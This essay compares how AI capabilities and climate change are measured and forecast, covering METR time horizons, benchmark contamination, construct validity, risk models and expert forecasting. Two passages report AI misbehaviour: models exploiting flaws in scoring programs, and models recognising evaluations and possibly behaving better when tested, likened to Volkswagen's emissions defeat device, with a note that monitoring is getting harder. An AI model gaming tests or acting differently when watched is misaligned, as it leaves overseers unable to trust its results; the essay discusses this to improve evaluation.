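*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, 2025) calculates the interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data. A computer randomly draws families of similar tasks, some more than once, then tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing whole families accounts for the fact that some tasks are related. METR's suite of about 230 tasks comes from only about 80 families, according to its note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026).

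#### Why the strongest models have the widest intervals

After correcting its method in early March 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom.

The error bars are wide mainly because the suite has too few tasks that the model fails. To estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The curve relating success to task length is therefore well constrained for short tasks but poorly constrained for long ones. The human completion times for long tasks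 are also more often guesses.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how much an estimate can depend on assumptions about untested tasks. The paper measured OpenAI's model on short-answer questions without written reasoning and fitted a time horizon of 150 minutes. When the analysis added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that the model would fail them all, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes.

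In January 2026, METR tried to keep up by enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increasing the number longer than eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals but also moved the estimates. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. By May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger suite.

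METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer tasks. The rest of its title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

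A wide interval is still useful if readers take it seriously. The interval for Opus 4.6 rules out a horizon of one hour, and it also shows that 12 hours is not a settled fact. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because all the models face the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones, as with models A and B above. But METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

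#### Errors that the bootstrap misses

The bootstrap measures how much the result depends on which tasks METR happened to use, but it doesn't cover mistakes in the analysis. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. METR (2026) explains in its modelling note that this is because results grow more sensitive to choices of this kind as models approach the top of the suite.

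The bootstrap also treats the human times as exact. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with uncertain human times. If the errors vary at random from task to task, the intervals widen by only 14%. But if METR's testers were all faster or all slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals usually differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. An estimate of 12 hours could mean about 5 hours or about 28.

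METR's time horizons may be wrong in both directions. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. On the other hand, METR's testers start each task without knowing the project, and METR thinks that an expert who already knew it would finish sooner. Its 2-hour tasks are closer to two hours of a new hire's time. These errors don't necessarily cancel out, and METR could reduce both by having a second group of people do the same tasks.

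The time-horizon scale is uneven, unlike the Celsius scale, where every degree is the same size. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain.

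Tasks of the same length also vary greatly in difficulty. An agent using GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that ignoring this variation makes horizons too long, because hard tasks lower the figure more than easy ones raise it. By that analysis, METR's 80% horizons are too long by a factor of about ten. METR suggests in its own note that they may instead be about 20% too short. Such a large disagreement over the same data is a good reason not to include an 80% horizon in an assessment without a warning.

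### Memorised answers and saturated tests

AI developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, which may include the questions and answers of published benchmarks. Researchers call this contamination. It inflates scores, and standard errors cannot measure that inflation.

Suppose 30 of the 300 questions in the earlier example had leaked, and model A had memorised the answers. Those 30 would count towards its 180 correct answers without measuring its ability. It got 150 of the other 270 questions right, or 55.6%, so the leak raised its score by 4.4 points. With 3,000 questions and the same share leaked, the error bar would shrink from 5.5 points to 1.8, but the score would still be 4.4 points too high. Extra readings from the Alabama satellites would likewise have made the result more precise without correcting the error.

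Reused material raises the risk. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed drew on earlier benchmarks or human exams. METR keeps some of its tasks private and tests openly available models only through services that don't store the data. These precautions don't stop a developer from training a model on similar problems, perhaps without METR in mind. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, METR had only 14 tasks in that range, and their topics were public. Training on those topics could have noticeably shifted the results.

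Models can also earn credit without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such cases by computer and by hand, and human reviewers judge any it finds. Climate scientists similarly screen weather records for implausible readings. An assessor could ask every tester to describe these checks and report how many scores changed as a result.

A different fault is saturation, when most models answer nearly everything correctly and a test can't separate the good from the very good. The best models now score around 95% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. The standard formula gives an error bar of about 3 points either way for a score of 95%, compared with nearly 7 points for a score of 60%. The error bar therefore narrows as scores approach 100%, even though the test becomes less useful for comparing models. If a few of the official answers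 are wrong, even a perfect model can't reach 100%, and the last few points may reflect the test writers' mistakes.

On METR's scale, saturation has the opposite effect and makes the interval very wide. This is less misleading, because a reader can see that the test has run out of sufficiently hard tasks. An assessor who cites a score near the ceiling should say so and treat it only as a lower bound on the model's ability.

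### Tests that do not measure what they name

Physicists agree on what temperature is, and a thermometer measures it, but a benchmark for "reasoning" or "safety" measures success on particular tasks. Somebody has to argue that those tasks represent reasoning or safety. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. They developed the idea for personality tests and similar tests, whose results nobody can check directly.

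Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmark papers they reviewed defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Of all the papers, 53.4% offered evidence that the test measured what it claimed to. Fewer than one benchmark in ten consisted of complete real-world tasks. In one of their examples, the AIME mathematics competition uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because contestants have no calculators, so a high score isn't evidence that a model handles harder numbers well.

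METR's measure is easier to understand than most because it is expressed in hours, but readers can easily take it to cover more than it does. In a note on its limitations, METR reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at only about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, although expensive jobs presumably take people longer.

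*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with figures from inside two companies. Naam finds that, at 80% success, horizons estimated on METR's scale are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He estimated the benchmark horizons by converting an index of many benchmarks to METR's scale, which may account for part of the gap, and each company measured its own mix of work. Even a gap a fraction of this size would be much larger than most of the statistical errors above. It would also be consistent with METR's warning that its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

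METR responded in its November update by adding tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks make the suite more representative, but they also bring in human graders, who may disagree. Testers would then need to report that disagreement as another source of error.

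The Global Climate Observing System has an advantage over AI assessors because the quantities on its list have agreed physical definitions. AI assessors could partly make up for this by reporting narrow results under narrow names. METR's data can support the claim that a system "completes well-specified software tasks", but not that it "can do a week's work". Assessors could also ask for a second suite of tasks, written by people who have not seen METR's. METR's January update was a weaker check than this would be, because the old and new suites shared many tasks.

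### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it suspects this, a safety test will understate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. Repeating the test won't correct the error, because the model can recognise the test every time.

When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before their release, it checks whether they suspect they are being evaluated. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, describes the institute's finding that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs in one such test. The figure measures suspicion, and the model may have behaved the same way without it. To correct the test results for this suspicion, researchers would need to know how much it changed the model's behavior.

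Presenting the same situation in several versions, some more obviously artificial than others, would show whether behaviour changes with the level of realism. This would be a better experiment than comparing runs in which the model raised the possibility that the situation was artificial with runs in which it didn't. A rate of 96% would leave only 20 runs out of 500 in the second group, and as the Wilson interval showed, finding no misbehaviour in 20 runs is compatible with misbehaviour in one case out of six. Those 20 would not be a random sample either, since something about them made the model less suspicious.

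Even the count of runs in which a model suspects a test depends on what the model writes down, so it would miss a model that suspected a test without writing so. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that monitors typically review both an AI agent's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. The institute's tests indicate that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

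An AI system may behave differently because it is being tested, and climate measurement has no real parallel to this. Climate instruments can disturb what they measure, as a ship does when it warms the water around it, but this is a physical effect that scientists can estimate with a second instrument.

Vehicle emissions offer a closer comparison. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory's instruments were accurate, and more laboratory tests would have given the same low readings. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable instruments on board.

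Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently during tests, whereas a model may learn to do so in training without anyone intending it. The remedy is similar, since testers can compare a model's conduct in evaluations with records of its conduct in ordinary use, with users' details removed. A consistent difference would give assessors an estimate of the systematic error, which they could report next to the statistical error. Companies hold the records of ordinary use, so outside testers would need their cooperation. Until they get it, an assessment can give an error bar for how often a model misbehaved in a test, but has no sound basis for giving one for ordinary use.

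## Projections from models, trends and expert judgement

Testers can check a measurement by repeating it, but nobody can measure the temperature of 2080 yet. Readers have to judge a projection for that year by the reasoning behind it and by how earlier projections turned out. Climate scientists have a good deal to offer on both.

### The physics and the shared experiments

A climate model is a program that divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes, often about 100 kilometres across, and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. The calculations follow conservation laws. For example, energy that arrives from the Sun must either return to space or warm something. These laws will still hold in 2080, so modellers can apply the same equations to conditions that nobody has observed. Clouds are too small for the boxes to capture, so modellers represent them with formulas fitted to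 observations. These formulas account for much of the disagreement between models.

Since 1995, research groups around the world have run the same experiments through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Each group raises carbon dioxide by 1% a year in one experiment and quadruples it at once in another. The groups also simulate the climate since 1850, which they can compare with the temperature record, and project the future climate under common emissions scenarios. Because the inputs are the same, any difference in the results must come from the models or from natural swings in the weather. The groups publish their output in a common format, so anyone can look for the cause.

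### How old projections turned out

*Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed through 2017. According to NASA, which had developed some of the models, 10 of the 17 closely matched the observations.

A projection can be wrong because the model is wrong or because people emitted more or less than expected. Hausfather and colleagues separated these causes by also calculating how much warming each model gave per unit of radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences. A well-known projection that James Hansen of NASA published in 1988 had overstated the warming by about half, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and refrigerant gases than the air now contains. Its warming per unit of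 forcing was much closer to observations. By this measure, Hausfather and colleagues found 14 of the 17 projections consistent with observations. A figure in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, plots a selection of the projections by both measures.

The later projections had an easier test because natural swings in temperature leave a wide margin for error over ten years. Those from the 1970s are stronger evidence, because most of the warming had yet to happen and modelers could not have adjusted their models to fit it. Climate scientists writing for RealClimate (2019) concluded that current models are probably getting things right "for mostly the right reasons".

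### Why the spread of an ensemble is not a probability range

Suppose 30 models give different amounts of warming for the same emissions, and 27 of the results lie between 2.3 and 4.6°C. The real warming does not necessarily have a 90% chance of falling in that range, because the models are not a random sample of possible models. Research groups take part because they have a model to run, and many of the models share components. The Met Office's atmosphere model, for example, is also part of Australian and South Korean climate models. Modellers also read the same papers and tune their formulas to the same observations. If every model leaves out a process, such as the release of carbon from some thawing soils, all the results may be wrong in the same direction.

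The calculation for grouped test questions applies here too. If the errors of 30 models have a correlation of 0.3, the models' average is only as precise as the average of about 3 independent models (30/(1 + 29 × 0.3) ≈ 3.1). With 100 models, the equivalent number would still be about 3.

The IPCC has long assumed that the spread of model results understates the real uncertainty. The Fifth Assessment Report took the temperature range that covered 90% of the models and judged it only 66% likely to contain the outcome. The Sixth Assessment Report also had to deal with some new models that ran too hot. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C across the newest models. The report used evidence from cloud physics, warming since the 19th century and ancient climates to estimate a sensitivity of about 3°C, and judged the true value at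 least 66% likely to lie between 2.5 and 4°C. Several of the hottest models also produced more warming over recent decades than thermometers had recorded.

The authors therefore used studies that adjusted the projections according to how well each model had reproduced past warming, and a much simpler model set to the assessed sensitivity, rather than simply averaging the ensemble. This lowered the top of the range. They still used the hot models to describe many regional effects at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of when each model reached it.

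### Ice sheets and the judgement of experts

Nobody knows how quickly the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets could break up in a much warmer world, and models of the process disagree widely. In 2018 a team led by the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' numerical judgements. The team asked 22 specialists for low, middle and high estimates of each ice sheet's contribution to sea level. The specialists also answered test questions to which the team knew the answers, and the team gave more weight to those who did well.

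For a world 5°C warmer by 2100, the combined median was 51 centimetres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. For 2°C of warming, the two figures were 26 and 81 centimetres.

The Sixth Assessment Report used this study but kept it out of its main range, which put total sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions at 0.63 to 1.01 metres. That range covered only processes judged quantifiable with reasonable confidence. The report separately stated, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. People planning a city's flood barrier can see both figures and know which one rests on weaker evidence.

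### Extending a trend

Most projections of AI capabilities start from a line fitted to past results. If a time horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/d)

METR originally estimated that the time horizon of AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent progress has been faster, and Newsroom America puts the doubling time at four months. Over 24 months, doubling every four months multiplies the time horizon by 64, while doubling every seven months multiplies it by about 11. A 12-hour horizon would grow to 768 hours (about 19 working weeks) at the faster rate and to about 130 hours (a little over three working weeks) at the slower one.

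The gap between the two trend lines grows from a factor of 2.4 after one year to 5.9 after two and more than 14 after three. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 times the bottom. Uncertainty about where the line starts would therefore matter more than the choice between these two slopes in a forecast for next year, but less after about three years.

The slope also depends on which tasks are in the test. When METR enlarged its suite of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 100-fold with a doubling time of 109 days and almost 300-fold with one of 89 days.

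In mid-January 2026 Ajeya Cotra used METR's data to forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th percentile was 40. Seven weeks later, when the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours, she thought her forecast was much too conservative. By November the best models were finishing tasks of about a working week, near the top of her range. Cotra had considered a faster trend but had not given it enough weight.

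A fitted line also gives no information about performance on work outside the test. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. According to Newsroom America, the main open question is how far this progress carries over to work where success is harder to define, such as choosing a research direction.

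#### A model of AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts advanced AI, uses a more elaborate model that includes the help AI gives to AI researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up that large by November. METR's estimate was uncertain, so this does not prove that the model was wrong, but the forecasters considered it a serious miss and began looking for the cause.

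They also made several simpler projections of when an AI system might replace a company's human researchers, with central dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The full model, limited to runs that matched the speed-up of 1.7, gave February 2027. All these dates span less than a year and a half, but one team chose all the methods and several of them depend on the same evidence about Anthropic, so a climate assessor would treat the projections as variants from one modelling group. If that evidence is misleading, most of the dates will be wrong.

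### Models of risk

A time horizon measures capability, but policymakers also want to know how much harm to expect. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) compares two ways of estimating harm and reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several of its authors had helped devise the methods, so the comparison is well informed but not independent.

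#### Scenario-based estimation

One method, from Malcolm Murray and colleagues, starts with a specific scenario, such as a criminal group using ransomware against hospitals. Modellers estimate how often attackers try, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. If there are 200 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each successful attack costs $2 million, the expected damage is 200 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $20 million a year.

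They then ask how AI would change each number. Experts look at a model's scores on relevant benchmarks and judge what those scores mean for real attackers. For example, attempts might rise to 300 and the success rate to 8%, which would bring the expected damage to $48 million. The experts give a range for each number, and a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws a value from each range and recalculates the total, producing an interval for the annual damage. A companion study applied the method to cyberattacks and found that AI increased the risk across attack types, sometimes by making attackers more capable and sometimes by letting them attack more often.

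#### Bayesian networks

The other method, which Krystal Jackson and others proposed, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. For example, "attackers can use a capable model" and "defenders have fixed the flaw" might each have an arrow to "attack succeeds". When modellers get new evidence about one of these events, they can recalculate the probabilities of the others. They want to estimate the probability that a threat passes a level at which a government or company has agreed to act, for instance by pausing a model's release.

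The probability tables behind the diagram grow quickly with the number of causes. An event with four possible causes, each either present or absent, needs 16 probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Analysts usually have to estimate these from sparse data. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it does not easily represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

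A network makes it easier to show that risks are correlated. Most current risk models treat each step of an attack as independent. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an AI system has a 60% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.6^5, or about 8%. But a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose instead that the system is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of completing each step, or weak, with a 30% chance. The average for each step is still 60%, but the chance of completing the attack is almost 30%, nearly four times the estimate that assumes independence.

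#### What the workshop left open

The experts found no satisfactory way to validate such models. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes these models describe have not occurred, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, records rarely show whether the attackers used AI, and damage estimates vary widely between sources. As more attackers use AI, there will also be fewer attacks without it for comparison.

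Jackson and colleagues suggest some partial checks. Modellers can vary each input to see which ones change the result, although a model can pass this test and still be wrong. They can also check one component at a time. In an uplift study, for example, novices attempt a hacking task with and without an AI model, and modellers can compare the difference with the figure they assumed. This is closest to how climate scientists test a formula for clouds against observations before putting it into a full model.

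Another concern was that modellers may cover only some of the possible scenarios. If they work through ten out of hundreds, the summed risk of those ten is a lower bound on the total. That figure could help a government choose between two protective measures, but it could not show that an AI model was safe.

The experts broadly agreed that the field needs several models rather than a single official one. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, that is some reason for confidence. Even models that give different estimates of damage may rank protective measures in the same order, and that ranking may be all a policymaker needs. The experts did not settle how to combine the results or how to explain disagreements to policymakers.

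Jackson and colleagues mention Bayesian model averaging, which weather forecasters use to give more weight to models with better records. Forecasters can score their models every day, but catastrophic AI risks offer no outcomes to score, so the weights would need another basis. Equal weights would count closely related models several times, and the models could overlap heavily because modellers in this small field draw on a few of the same benchmarks and experts.

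CMIP's practice of running different models on the same inputs would transfer more easily, because it does not require observed outcomes. Several groups could model one attack scenario with the same benchmark scores and the same number of attackers, and publish their results in the same format. If their estimates still differed tenfold, the groups would know that the difference came from the structure of their models. Nobody can tell this when each group also chooses its own inputs.

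### Surveys and forecasting panels

Risk modellers often have to fill gaps in their data with expert judgement, but few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. Some modellers have tried using AI systems to simulate experts. Jackson and colleagues report promising results but warn of circularity, because the systems making the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed.

Surveys of experts have become quite large. The survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) included 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2026). The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, people in industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have done exceptionally well in forecasting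 tournaments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers LEAP's survey of April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

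A median hides much of this uncertainty. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in LEAP forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An assessor who published only the range of the experts' best guesses would leave out the uncertainty within each expert's forecast.

Some of the forecasts were out of date almost immediately. The panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that AI models would reach by the end of 2026, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

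#### Forecasts with known results

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

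By contrast, the forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually captured. Assessors therefore can't adjust forecasts on the assumption that forecasters are generally too pessimistic about technology.

Two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue", were more accurate than the individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts but no more accurate than the trend rule.

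Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a later survey whose forecasts were more accurate. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, most with some experience in AI, forecast where AI would be a year later. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
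|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

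The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, with errors in both directions. Some were less impressive than they look, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% around the time respondents were answering. The forecasts of AI's effects in the world were worse. Respondents expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern.

#### Who underestimated AI

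In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

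The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven, though mathematicians may take several years to validate it formally. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. As a member of LEAP in August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but models had reached 94% by September 2026.

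Revenue grew faster than expected too. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Todd blames part of his error on treating the faster progress since 2024 as possibly temporary, which often led him to forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% can take about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

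Not all forecasters underestimated AI progress. The 421 volunteers in Epoch AI's analysis predicted the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 almost exactly, while most of LEAP's panel, answering months later, expected a lower score for a year after that. An assessor who chose between the two groups by their credentials would probably have picked the worse forecast. Other forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, described an extremely rapid rise in AI capabilities. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

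### Whether a record of forecasts can replace theory

A sceptic might accept these scores and still object that an IPCC-style range for AI projections would be false precision. Physics limits how much a given amount of carbon dioxide can warm the planet, but no known law requires time horizons to keep doubling, so a range around the trend only describes how well the trend line fits past data.

Hausfather and colleagues could separate errors in a climate model's physics from errors in its assumed emissions because physicists know how forcing and temperature are related. AI forecasters have no comparable theory, so when a forecast fails, it is much harder to tell whether they misjudged the growth of computing power, the improvement in methods or what the two would make possible. AI researchers do have scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating the computing power used in training to a model's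 errors in predicting text, but these curves don't show at what point a model becomes able to carry out a cyberattack. Forecasters could make failures somewhat easier to explain by stating how much computing power they assume, so that others could later check that assumption separately.

However, assessors can set useful ranges without a theory. Car insurers have no theory of when a particular driver will crash, but they can set premiums from past claims. AI assessors could use past forecasts in the same way. If experts say they are 80% sure that a result will fall within their ranges, and only half the results do, an assessor can widen the next set of ranges. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved forecasts, in which predicted probabilities generally matched how often events occurred, although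 the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

The record of AI forecasts is still short. The four measures of AI progress in the 2022 tournament all came out higher than expected, probably for much the same reasons, so they are closer to one test than four. Accuracy in one area may also not carry over to another. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who predicted AI's capabilities well have done much worse on politics and culture. For instance, *AI 2027* projected that China would merge its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026, but the companies still compete.

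Short-term accuracy is also a poor guide to whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate participants were on the resolved questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

Climate and AI also differ less than the sceptic claims. When IPCC authors reached the limits of their ice-sheet models, they turned to expert judgement, gave it low confidence and kept it separate from the main range. AI assessors could do much the same. Some year-ahead forecasts of benchmark scores, time horizons and company revenue have already been scored against outcomes, and assessors could use them to build a range, provided they make it wide and state how accurate past forecasts were. The LEAP panel's dates for AGI have no such record. An assessor could still report them, along with the experts'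 disagreement, but in a separate paragraph and without calling them a projection.

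## Scenarios shared between research groups

Climate scientists work from scenarios, which are internally consistent descriptions of possible futures that serve as inputs to research. They don't try to forecast how much carbon dioxide people will emit in 2080, because that depends on future elections, wars and inventions. Thousands of researchers use the same few scenarios, a practice called scenario linkage. Studies of warming, crop yields and flood damage can therefore all describe the same possible future, and readers can combine their results.

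### From a storyline to a damage estimate

A climate scenario starts as a storyline, a short written account of how the world might develop. In one storyline, countries become more nationalist, trade less and lose interest in climate policy. Demographers and economists turn each storyline into figures for population and income. Modelling teams then enter these figures into an integrated assessment model, a program that represents energy, land use and the economy together, to calculate the resulting emissions.

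The emissions in each scenario also have to continue from the historical record, so that every study starts from the same levels. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest set, in which every scenario matches observed emissions for 2023. Simpler models convert the emissions into concentrations of gases for the groups that need them. Full climate models then calculate temperature, rainfall and other conditions around the world.

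Researchers who study impacts get the scenario's projected weather from the climate modellers. They also use maps, based on the storyline, of where people live, what they grow and how much water they use. They need both because the harm from a flood depends on how deep the water is and who lives in its path.

*Distribution of economic damages due to climate-driven sea-level rise across European regions* uses a single scenario of rapid growth fuelled by oil, gas and coal, with very high emissions. It takes a coastal model's estimates of flood damage in each region, assuming no new public sea defences were built after 2015. It then compares the effect on European industries with a baseline in which every region's economy grows by 2% a year. The study presents the scenario as a severe stress test rather than a prediction.

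The modelling teams leave the effects of climate change out of their storylines, so the projected economy of 2080 has lost nothing to heat or flooding. Impact researchers subtract those losses later and would otherwise count them twice. The omission makes the hottest scenarios somewhat unrealistic, since a badly damaged economy might emit less. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept this and judge their scenarios plausible only on the assumption that climate change has no effects.

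### From the 2000 scenarios to the current set

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, used four simple emissions scenarios, one for business as usual and three with policies to limit emissions. In 2000 it published a special report with a much richer set, in which six modelling teams turned storylines into numbers. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), most of whose authors have written for the IPCC, explains that these scenarios passed slowly between research groups because climate modellers had to wait for mitigation researchers to produce the emissions figures, and impact researchers had to wait for the climate modellers.

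For the next set, researchers changed the order to save time. The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) gave climate modellers four paths for greenhouse gases straight away, and other teams worked out the storylines afterwards. The four were RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, each named after its radiative forcing in 2100 in watts per square metre.

The five storylines, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), came out in 2017. They describe worlds of sustainability, middle-of-the-road development, regional rivalry, inequality and fossil-fuelled growth. Researchers combined a storyline with a level of forcing, hence labels such as SSP5-8.5. They could then hold warming constant and vary the society, for example to see how much more harm 2°C would do in a poor and divided world.

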